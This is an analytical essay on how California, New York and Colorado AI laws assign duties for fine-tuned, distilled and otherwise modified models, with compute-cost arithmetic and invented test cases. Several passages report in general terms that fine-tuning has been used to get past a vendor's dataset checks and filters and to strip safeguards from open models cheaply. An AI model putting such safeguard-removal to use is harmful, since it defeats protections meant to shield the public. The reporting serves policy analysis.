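# Who Answers for a Modified AI Model: Derivative and Fine-Tuned Models in US State Legislation

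## Models built on other models and the state laws that address them

Training a large AI model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while modifying an existing one can cost a few thousand. Many companies that sell AI products therefore adapt a model that another company trained to their own trade. The company that trained the starting model is the original developer, and whoever changes it is the modifier. When US state legislators began to write duties for AI developers in 2024, they had to decide which of the two should be responsible for the modified model. California, New York and Colorado made different choices.

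*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) puts the number of modifiers in the thousands. It notes that Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be altered versions of others. A modifier can make a model more dangerous, even unintentionally, by making it more capable or by weakening the original developer's safeguards.

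Williams and colleagues, writing about the European Union and the United Kingdom, describe options that any legislature has. Duties on modifiers reach the person who created the new risk, but they also cover a very large and varied group, many of them small firms and individuals. Duties on original developers fall on companies with money and staff, but those companies may respond by forbidding useful changes, and they cannot foresee every change. A legislature can also rely on ordinary liability law and voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues conclude that original developers will need some duties to limit the risks of modification, and that direct duties on modifiers may be warranted where modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

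### How one company builds on another's model

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting the weights, and each adjustment takes many arithmetic steps, or operations. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that someone has already trained. How much of the fine-tuning the original developer can see depends mostly on where the weights are stored.

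In the most closely supervised arrangement, the model's weights never leave the original developer's computers. The modifier picks a model from the developer's list and uploads a file of examples, such as past questions with the answers it wants. The developer's machines run the further training and return the name of the tuned model, which the modifier can then use over the internet. OpenAI's reference page *Create fine-tuning job* describes this procedure. The developer holds the data and the tuned weights, and every later request passes through its systems. It can refuse a dataset, test the result or close the account. OpenAI seems to run at least one such test, since a March 2026 thread title on the OpenAI Developer Community forum mentions a tuning job that failed during a "moderation eval".

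These checks have limits. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the service to act on harmful instructions, getting past both the dataset inspection and the input and output filters. In another experiment, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. The customer is poorly placed to notice such damage because, although it knows its own data well, it knows very little about the base model.

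The vendor also decides how long customers can fine-tune its models and use the tuned versions. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot start new tuning jobs. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

The original developer has much less control over an "open-weight" model, one whose weights it has published for anyone to download. A modifier can fine-tune the model on its own or rented machines without the original developer seeing the data or the result. The original developer cannot recall the copy. It can still enforce the licence, but only if it learns what the modifier did. Having the weights also lets the modifier examine its own changes more thoroughly than a customer who works through a vendor's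 service can.

Further training on open weights can be a large undertaking. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor first continued the base model's general training on text dominated by computer code. Most of the computing for this stage went to training on passages of up to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by a shorter phase with passages of 256,000 and a brief one on selected coding tasks. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores rather than example answers. The system draws a coding problem, lets the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make better attempts more likely. Cursor updated all the weights this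 way.

A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's share rose to 85 percent for Composer 2.5, which was built on the same starting weights. One can reasonably question whether such a model is still a version of Kimi.

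Cursor did not name the base model when it launched Composer 2. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the public found out only after Kimi employees had examined the product. Moonshot then stated, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used Kimi through another company's hosted training platform as part of an authorised commercial partnership. So a developer can use an open-weight model under a contract and train it on a third company's platform, but the contract does not guarantee that users will be told whose model they are using.

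In distillation, the modifier collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, usually smaller, model to reproduce them, without copying the teacher's weights. Cursor did this on a small scale inside its own system when it added layers that speed up the model's replies and trained them to match the exact probabilities that the main part of the model gave to each possible next token. A company that distils someone else's closed model generally gets less information, mainly the text of the replies. The original developer can see the company's requests and can cut off the account if it notices an unusual volume or pattern, but it has no technical control over the smaller model once that model exists. If the teacher is open-weight and runs on the modifier's own machines, the original developer does not see the requests either.

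Finally, a modifier can leave the weights alone and write software around the model. Engineers call this scaffolding when the software organises the model's work, for example by splitting a task into steps or having several copies check one another. The modifier may also give the model tools, such as a search engine or access to a company's files, or write better instructions. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor sees the text going in and out and can withdraw the model, but it often cannot see what the product does with the answer, such as whether a score is used to rank job applicants or restaurants.

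Changes of this kind can matter a good deal even though they take little computation. Williams and colleagues report research by Davidson and others on techniques that improve a finished model, including tools, scaffolding, better prompts and fine-tuning. Most of these techniques raised test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. Although the computation used to change a model can be counted, it is therefore at best a rough guide to the size of the change's effect.

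### Turning operations into dollars

The laws on the most powerful models set their thresholds in computing operations, usually 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, also used dollar amounts. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer was to price its computing at the average market rate for cloud computing when training or fine-tuning began, not at what it actually paid. Anyone who applies these laws needs a way to convert between operations and dollars.

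Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's widely used H100 at the precision common in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of the rated speed is a reasonable assumption. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one chip-hour yields

10^15 × 3,600 × 0.40 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

At $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 million rents 4 million chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations. At the same price, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million.

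A price of $2.50 an hour is close to right for 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that customers on one-year contracts paid $1.70 an hour for an H100 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, with prices still climbing. The evidence for 2024 is patchier. Miller (2026), in *Understanding Nvidia's Upcoming Price Increase for H100 GPU Rentals*, describes a fall between 2024 and 2025 from a peak of around $8 to between $1 and $2, but doesn't specify the type of contract. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $1.35 in October 2024 and $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100 but also cheaper ones, so an H100 alone probably cost more in both years. SemiAnalysis also found customers in early 2026 renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years before, which suggests that contract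 prices in 2023 and 2024 were not far from today's.

At $8 an hour, $10 million buys 1.8 × 10^24 operations. At $1.70 it buys 8.5 × 10^24, and at $1 it buys 1.4 × 10^25. This range matters more than the midpoint because two companies could do identical work a year apart and fall on different sides of a dollar threshold.

The figure of 1.4 × 10^18 also depends on the chip, and is best treated as a conversion for one common chip. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's newer B300 chips in an 8-bit number format, which is faster but less precise than the usual 16 bits. The frontier laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without regard to precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Newer chips also rent for more per hour but perform more operations in that hour.

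### Four cases

The cases below are invented, and their numbers stay the same under each law so the outcomes can be compared. The costs use the $2.50 conversion and cover only computing, not salaries, data or a vendor's markup.

| Case | What happens | Computing in the base model | Computing the modifier adds | Approximate cost of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | An employer tunes a closed model through the vendor's service, on its own hiring records, to rank job applicants | 3 × 10^26 | 10^21 | $1,700 |
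| B | A company trains an open-weight model further | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | $104 million |
| C | A company trains a larger open-weight model further | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | $69 million |
| D | A company distils a frontier model into a smaller one | More than 10^26 | At most about 3.5 × 10^24 | $6 million |

Case A is the ordinary one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight in use and each token of text. For a model that uses 32 billion weights at a time, as Kimi K2.5 does, 10^21 operations would cover about five billion tokens, or millions of pages, which is ample for a large employer's files. The employer uses the tuned model to help decide who gets a job, though its tuning adds about one part in 300,000 to the computing already used to train the model.

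In Case B, neither company reaches 10^26 operations alone, but together they reach 1.1 × 10^26, and the modifier performed more than half of them. Composer 2 is a real example of a model whose modifier used more compute than the original developer, by a wider margin than in Case B.

Case C reverses the proportions. The base model is already well past 10^26 when the modifier gets it, and the modifier adds another fifth of that amount, for a total of 2.4 × 10^26. The addition costs $69 million, which makes it a serious research project by ordinary standards, but that is small next to the about $347 million the base would have cost at the same rate.

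The $6 million in Case D would buy about 3.5 × 10^24 operations if the company spent it all on renting chips, and fewer if it also had to pay for the teacher model's outputs. The smaller model may inherit much of the frontier model's skill in some area while its own training run stays far below every threshold measured in operations.

### Where the laws stand

Two kinds of state law are relevant. California's and New York's frontier laws regulate the models trained with the most computing power because those models might contribute to disasters. Colorado's laws regulate systems that help make decisions about people, for instance in hiring or lending, regardless of the size of the model they use. The status of these laws as of December 2026 is as follows.

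| Law | What it regulates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Very large models and their derivatives | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Governor signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | "High-risk" AI systems | Legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect |
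| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people | Due to take effect 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047 never became law, but it remains the most detailed attempt by a US state to classify modified models, and both frontier laws descend from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law as a pared-down successor that omits SB 1047's outside audits and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

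New York's act has existed in two forms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and amendments then brought it into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final version to 27 March 2026. Summaries from 2025 describe tests that are no longer in the act, including one for developers who had spent $100 million on computing. The state is preparing to apply the final text. Its registration portal for the largest developers opened in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later,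 according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, which takes effect in 2027.

Colorado's governor signed the repeal of the state's 2024 AI act and its replacement together on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date, although a lawsuit has put enforcement on hold (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). No one has had to comply with the 2024 act, but its definition of a modification is still worth knowing because the 2026 legislators kept the term and changed its meaning.

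### The questions to ask, in order

A modifier can work out its legal position under each of these laws by asking the same five questions in order. An early answer often makes a later question unnecessary.

1. What did the modifier change? It may have adjusted the weights, written software around them, or trained a separate model on the outputs. Some of the laws treat these very differently, and a count of training operations means little if nobody trained anything.

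2. How much computing did the change take? The modifier needs its own figure and the base model's, since a law may look at either or at the sum. Where a law also sets a dollar amount, it needs the market price on the day the work began. With open weights the base figure may have to come from what the original developer chose to publish.

3. Who did it? In Case A the vendor's machines carry out the training, on the employer's data and at the employer's request, so even this can be unclear. Revenue belongs here as well, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on companies that took in more than $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included.

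4. What does anyone use the result for? Under the frontier laws this hardly affects who counts as a developer. In Colorado it is close to the whole question, and it is the reason that $1,700 of computing in Case A may carry legal duties when $104 million in Case B may carry none there.

5. Which law is in force? For conduct in December 2026 the answer, among the five in the table, is SB 53 alone. A company that releases a modified model in January 2027 will have to look at New York's act too, and at Colorado's replacement law if the model helps decide who is hired, insured or given a loan.

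## Sorting a modified model under California's SB 1047

SB 1047 sorted modified versions of a very large model into two classes. A large enough modification produced a new "covered model", and the modifier became a developer with its own duties. A smaller one was supposed to produce a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer still had to take reasonable care. The definitions are in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text that both houses passed in late August. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court or agency ever had to apply the definitions, and some of the difficulties below have no official answer.

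### When a modified model became a new covered model

The sorting starts with whether the base model was a covered model. It was if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used computing that would have cost more than $100 million at market prices. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million, so any model over the operations threshold was also over the dollar threshold. Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, so a developer could exceed that count without having a covered model. Some customers paid prices in that range in 2024 and 2025.

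A modified model could be a derivative only if its base model was covered. If the base was covered, the next question is whether the modifier fine-tuned it. The bill defines fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained covered model, or of a derivative, "by exposing it to additional data". This includes a wide range of methods, from a tuning job with a few hundred examples to months of continued general training like Cursor's work on Kimi. It probably includes reinforcement learning too, since the practice problems are new data. But further training of a model that isn't covered, however extensive, is not "fine-tuning" under the bill.

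A fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right when the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that many operations cost about $52 million, so at 2026 prices anyone who met the compute threshold also met the cost threshold.

The person who did this training was a developer. The definition covered anyone who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, either by training a model with enough computing or by fine-tuning an existing covered model or derivative with more than the set amounts. The words "or derivative" were needed because even an unmodified, downloaded copy of the weights counted as a derivative. The modifier's revenue and plans for the model did not affect whether it was a developer.

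Open-weight models are often modified by several parties in turn, and under SB 1047 each party counted only its own work. Suppose one company fine-tunes a covered model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the result, and a second company adds another 2 × 10^25. Their combined total passes the threshold, but neither company is a developer under the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person had to perform the entire threshold amount to take on duties, because a modifier may have no way to know how much fine-tuning an open model had before its release. He adds that ordinary common-law standards would deal with companies that deliberately split a run to stay below the threshold.

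### The four kinds of derivative

A modified model that was not a new covered model could still be a covered model derivative. The final text has a closed list of four:

1. an unmodified copy of a covered model;
2. a copy that someone has changed after training by means unrelated to fine-tuning, for example by giving it tools or removing its safeguards;
3. a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
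4. a copy that someone has combined with other software.

Law-firm summaries are unreliable on the item covering fine-tuned copies. The law blog Inside Global Tech gives the condition as "at least" 3 × 10^25 operations, which reverses it and makes these derivatives identical to new covered models. Pillsbury lists fine-tuned copies with no conditions at all. Foley & Lardner (2024) include every copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, which matches the July version they were describing but not the final one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reproduce the fine-tuning condition correctly but omit copies combined with other software.

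The correct wording has an odd result because it makes $10 million a minimum both in the definition of a new covered model, where one would expect it, and in the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the two clauses sort fine-tuned copies as follows.

| Operations used in fine-tuning | Cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | Status under the fine-tuning clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 6 × 10^24 | $10 million or less | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model |
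| About 6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | $10 million to $52 million | Derivative |
| 3 × 10^25 or more | $52 million or more | New covered model |

Almost all fine-tuning falls in the top row. An unmodified copy of a covered model is a derivative, and so is a copy with $20 million of extra training, but a copy fine-tuned for $2,000 is not.

### Was the gap a mistake?

The California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024 did not have this gap. It defined any copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, whatever the fine-tuning cost, and its definition of a fine-tuned covered model had no dollar condition either. By 22 August both definitions included the $10 million condition, in the same words as in the final bill, as a California Legislature comparison of the two versions shows.

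Calvin's overview says the amendment was meant to protect people who build on open models, so that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would not be a developer "and thus has no obligations". Putting the condition in the definition of a new covered model fully achieves that. Putting it in the definition of a derivative as well does nothing for small modifiers, who already had no duties as makers of derivatives. It could relieve only the original developer, and Calvin mentions no such aim. The overview also discusses whether the original developer is responsible when a bad actor modifies a safe model to make it dangerous, and says this depends on whether the original model materially enabled the harm. There would be little reason to discuss this if most such modifications had just dropped out of the bill.

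The indexing clause supports the same reading. From 2026 the dollar amounts in the definition of a covered model were to rise with inflation, but the definition of a derivative has no matching provision, so the two $10 million figures would have diverged. Someone seems to have copied the phrase from one definition into the other without the provisions around it. Informed readers at the time also seem to have missed it. *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi's long walkthrough of the August bill, says fine-tunes need 3 × 10^25 operations "to become non-derivative", which assumes that everything smaller is a derivative.

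On the other side, the condition appears twice in the definition of a derivative, once for the period before 2027 and once for the period after, and it went through the final votes unchanged. A court would start from those words. The condition is still most likely a drafting error, and a court could have corrected it by relying on the bill's instruction that it "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". A court could also have read "the cost of which" as referring to the 3 × 10^25 operations named just before it, not to the amount the modifier actually used. On that reading, a cheap fine-tune would be a derivative so long as a full 3 × 10^25 operations would cost more than $10 million. That reading is strained, because the same phrase in the definition of a new covered model most naturally means the cost of the computing used.

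### Whether the rest of the list closes the gap

A cheaply fine-tuned copy is not an unmodified one, but it may fall under another heading if the modifier also changed it in some other way. Nothing in the list makes the four kinds exclusive, so a copy that someone has both fine-tuned and connected to a search engine has had a change "unrelated to fine-tuning" and qualifies on that ground.

The item on software is broader. Most fine-tuned models end up inside a product, and a model inside a product is a copy combined with other software. The bill uses "copy" for fine-tuned versions too, so this item mostly closes the gap for commercial uses.

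A bare file of fine-tuned weights may still fall outside the bill's list of derivatives. Suppose someone spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open-weight covered model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, then posts the weights for download. They have not combined the weights with anything. The bill lists removing safeguards as an example of a post-training modification, but this person removed them by fine-tuning, so the change is not "unrelated to fine-tuning". This is close to the case that most worried the bill's supporters. A court would have reason to hesitate before ruling that the file becomes a derivative as soon as anyone loads it into software. All weights need some software to run, so under that reading every working copy of a covered model would be combined with software, and the rest of the list would be nearly pointless.

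SB 1047 counts even unmodified copies as derivatives, so the drafters cannot have thought that copies simply remained covered models. This is a difficulty for another possible reading, under which a tuned file is still a covered model because its weights are the product of more than 10^26 operations costing more than $100 million and the original developer performed the initial training.

The gap would have had limited practical effect, because the original developer's testing had to address "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size. The gap affected the duties that depended on the word "derivative".

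### How the drafters arrived at 3 × 10^25

LegiScan (2024), a service that tracks legislation, lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September 2024. The first, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had a much simpler rule. A "derivative model" was any model derived from another, including a modified or unmodified copy and a combination with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model was excluded. The main duties fell on the developer of the non-derivative original, and no amount of further training by someone else ended them. If a company had trained an open-weight model further with ten times the original computing, the result would still have been a derivative of someone else's model.

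The February bill offered the original developer an exemption, which it called a "positive safety determination" and which the California Legislature renamed the "limited duty exemption" in April. A developer could claim it by certifying, before training began, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability in the planned model, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for post-training modifications, so a model that was harmless on release but dangerous after other people fine-tuned it would not have qualified.

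The amendments of 5 June were the first to limit which models counted as derivatives. A model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected to the $100 million condition that the same amendments added to the definition of a covered model, but called the limit on derivatives "a big very welcome fix". The argument was that if a modifier adds less than a quarter, the model is still mostly the original developer's work, so the original developer should bear the consequences. Without a limit, a company that released open weights could have been liable for essentially unrelated models that others trained on top of them. Modifiers need the original figure to apply the limit, and the June text required developers who enabled others to fine-tune a model to give them enough information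 to calculate the percentage.

The 25 percent threshold lasted about two weeks. On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), proposed amendments replacing it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This slightly raised the threshold for the smallest possible covered model, which had been 2.5 × 10^25 (25 percent of 10^26), but lowered it considerably for larger models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the threshold fell from 2.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, or 3 percent of the original compute.

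The committee described the threshold as the point at which responsibility "switches over to the party that fine-tuned the model". It did not explain how the number was derived, and had doubts about it. Up to that point, the original developer would have to guarantee the safety of a model to which someone else had added nearly a third of the original computing, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". The committee noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked specifications, while OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The first number is 65 million times the second. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since a change in behaviour can be as mild as a new tone of voice and the bill was concerned with mass casualties.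 But the committee was right that the threshold measures how much computing the modifier used, which may have little to do with how dangerous the result is.

The same amendments abolished the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that a developer cannot know what a model will be capable of before training it, and the committee agreed that this was confusing. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models entirely from a bill premised on the risks of all models above a certain size. The new definitions also closed a loophole in the old bill, which exempted derivatives from most requirements and counted unmodified copies as derivatives. A developer could have copied its own model to a second set of machines and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee responded by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives.

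### Who could change the numbers

The committee addressed its doubts by letting a regulator revise the thresholds. The final bill required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after, resetting both the 10^26 figure for original training and the 3 × 10^25 figure for fine-tuning. The agency had to consider how much computing had gone into models found reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal law, and the views of industry, academics and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the original figures would stay in force until it acted.

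The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. The committee had noted in June that if 10^26 operations ever cost less than $100 million, and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature would have to act. The August amendment was meant to set a fixed dollar amount for fine-tuning, and Calvin presented it as a guarantee that smaller runs would "never produce obligations".

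That guarantee would have limited the agency's power to tighten the rule. If the agency found that 10^24 operations of fine-tuning, about $1.7 million of computing, could make a covered model seriously dangerous, it could lower the compute threshold to that level. But a modifier who spent $10 million or less would still not be a developer. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the agency could in effect lower the threshold only from 3 × 10^25 operations to about 6 × 10^24, a factor of five, and it could lower it less as computing got cheaper. If prices fell to about a fifth of their 2026 level, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million. A modifier could then exceed the compute threshold without producing either a new covered model or a derivative under the fine-tuning clauses.

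SB 1047's compute threshold is also the same for base models of every size, whereas the European Commission's 2025 guideline sets its threshold at one third of the original model's compute, so the threshold is higher for larger models.

### The four cases

The successive drafts would have sorted the four cases quite differently.

| Case | February 2024 | 5 June 2024 | 3 July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
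| A: employer tunes a closed model | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative, but only through the item on software |
| B: 6 × 10^25 added to a base of 5 × 10^25 | Derivative | Not a derivative; unclear whether covered | Probably neither | Probably neither |
| C: 4 × 10^25 added to a base of 2 × 10^26 | Derivative | Derivative | New covered model | New covered model |
| D: distillation for $6 million | Arguable | Arguable | Neither | Neither |

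**Case A.** The base model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, is covered at any plausible price of compute. The employer used 10^21 operations, one thirty-thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold, so it is not a developer. It spent $1,700, so the clause on fine-tuned copies doesn't apply either. The tuned model is a derivative because the employer uses it to rank applicants, which in practice means connecting it to the software that holds the applications. The vendor is therefore responsible for it as the original developer. The drafters evidently wanted this result, but here it depends on how the employer happens to use the model. The tuning ran on the vendor's machines, but that doesn't affect the result because the vendor was already the developer of the base model.

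**Case C** is the clearest. The base model is covered because it would have cost about $347 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and about $139 million at $1. The modifier used 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, and they cost more than $10 million at either price. The modifier has therefore made a new covered model and is its developer. Under the 5 June draft, the modifier would not have made a new covered model, because 4 × 10^25 operations is only 20 percent of the original computing.

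However, the original developer may still bear some responsibility for the new model. The item on copies combined with other software sets no upper limit on fine-tuning. If a lightly tuned copy inside a product is a derivative of the base model, the same wording would cover a heavily tuned copy, so the modifier's product could be both a new covered model and a derivative of the old one. The committee plainly meant responsibility to pass from one company to the other. A court could respect that intent by reading the software item as not applying to a copy that has become a covered model. But the more broadly the court reads that item to include cheap fine-tunes, the harder it is to justify excluding expensive ones.

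The bill leaves the status of the model in **Case B** unclear. The base model took 5 × 10^25 operations and is not covered, so the modifier's work is not "fine-tuning" under the definition. The 3 × 10^25 threshold therefore does not apply, although the modifier did twice that amount at a cost of $104 million. The finished model could be covered only under the general definition, as a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Its weights result from 1.1 × 10^26 operations, worth about $191 million, but the definition does not specify whether one company must have performed them all.

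Even if the two companies' computing is added together, it is hard to find anyone to hold responsible. A developer is a person who performs the initial training of a covered model with a sufficient quantity of computing, and neither company alone used 10^26 operations. The original developer finished its work on a model that was not covered, and the modifier did not do the "initial" training in any ordinary sense. Calvin's remark that a person must do the whole threshold amount concerned fine-tuning, but it suggests that the drafters thought of each company's computing separately. The better reading is that nobody in Case B had duties under SB 1047, though one can argue that the modifier knowingly carried the model past 10^26 and that a liberal construction should make it the developer. SB 53 has an express rule for adding later training to the original.

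**Case D** falls outside the final text for a different reason. All four kinds of derivative are copies of a covered model, and a model distilled into fresh weights is not a copy of its teacher. Its own training used at most 3.5 × 10^24 operations, far below 10^26. The February bill might have covered it, because that definition included any model that was "a derivative of another", gave copies and software combinations only as examples, and excluded only "entirely independently trained" models. A model trained on another model's answers is arguably not independent of it. The June committee amendments replaced this definition with a closed list of copies. The outcome would change if the company began with a copy of a covered model's weights and trained that copy on the teacher's outputs. That is fine-tuning, so the same rules would apply to the smaller model as to the one in Case A.

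## What SB 1047 asked of the original developer for other people's versions

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a modifier who stayed below the fine-tuning threshold had no safety duties, but the original developer had several for the modified model. Some applied to all derivatives, including copies the developer had never seen, and others only to derivatives "controlled by the developer". A company that kept its weights on its own machines had both sets of duties. Once a company published its weights, only the first set applied to copies other people held.

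### Duties for every derivative, and duties for controlled ones

The duties began before training, when the developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This was the bill's term for disasters such as a mass-casualty weapons attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure that kills many people or does at least $500 million of damage. The protocol had to include a testing procedure for both the model and its derivatives. In it, the developer also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications and with the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model.

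SB 1047 would have required the original developer, before release, to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards on the model and its derivatives, and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions, and any critical harm from them, to that derivative. A vendor that runs the model can do much of this tracing by logging requests. A company that publishes weights would have had to build an identifying mark into the model's output, and someone modifying the model might be able to remove it.

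Finally, the bill barred the developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Releasing a model that behaved well in the developer's own tests could therefore be unlawful if predictable changes by other people would make it dangerous.

| Duty | Versions it reached | Effect on a copy someone else had downloaded |
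|---|---|---|
| Testing, including for later modifications | The model and all derivatives | Developer had to consider likely changes before release |
| Reasonable care over safeguards | The model and all derivatives | Developer had to build them in before release |
| Attribution of actions and harms | The model and all derivatives | Only as far as reasonably possible |
| No release at unreasonable risk | The model and all derivatives | Applied to the decision to publish |
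| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | Versions the developer controlled | None |
| Cybersecurity | The developer's model and the derivatives it controlled | None |
| Reporting safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer's model and the derivatives it controlled | None, unless the incident also affected the developer's own model |

The bill did not define "controlled". State senator Scott Wiener, its author, wrote in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the shutdown duty ended once a model was no longer in the developer's possession. That means the developer would not have had to shut down a copy held by a stranger who had downloaded the weights. It is less clear whether the duty would have applied if another company hosted the model under a contract that let the original developer order a shutdown, as a commercial licence might. A court would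 probably have asked whether the developer had the practical power to switch the model off, since "full shutdown" meant that the model stopped operating.

### After a company publishes its weights

The developer of an open-weight model had to take nearly all of the required care before publishing it. After publication, the developer still had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year and, from 2026, pay for an annual outside audit. But if it found a new danger, it could change only its own copy and future releases.

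The developer also had to file an annual statement of compliance while the covered model, or any derivative it controlled, remained in use or available. If the developer took the weights off its website while thousands of people kept using downloaded copies, the duty to file probably ended, because those copies were derivatives outside its control. The bill could have been clearer on this.

SB 1047 neither banned open weights nor exempted them, and the difficult decision for a developer was whether to publish its weights at all. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this could hardly have argued that training its model to refuse dangerous requests was enough. If the model without its safeguards could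 give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer would have had to remove that ability in a way that was hard to reverse, or keep the weights private.

The drafting gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies probably would not have weakened the ban on unsafe releases much, because the bill defined critical harm to include harm that a covered model "materially enabled". If someone spent $200 removing a model's safeguards and used the result in an attack, the fine-tuned copy might not have counted as a derivative, but the original model would still have helped make the attack possible.

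### The limits on responsibility

The definition of critical harm excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

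The last exclusion is the most useful to an original developer whose model someone else has changed. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model to break into power stations. The developer has a good defence if the attacker could have used an equally capable model from another company. This defence is much weaker for whichever company has published the most capable open model. It is also uncertain, because "materially enabled" can be read more broadly than it is in the summary.

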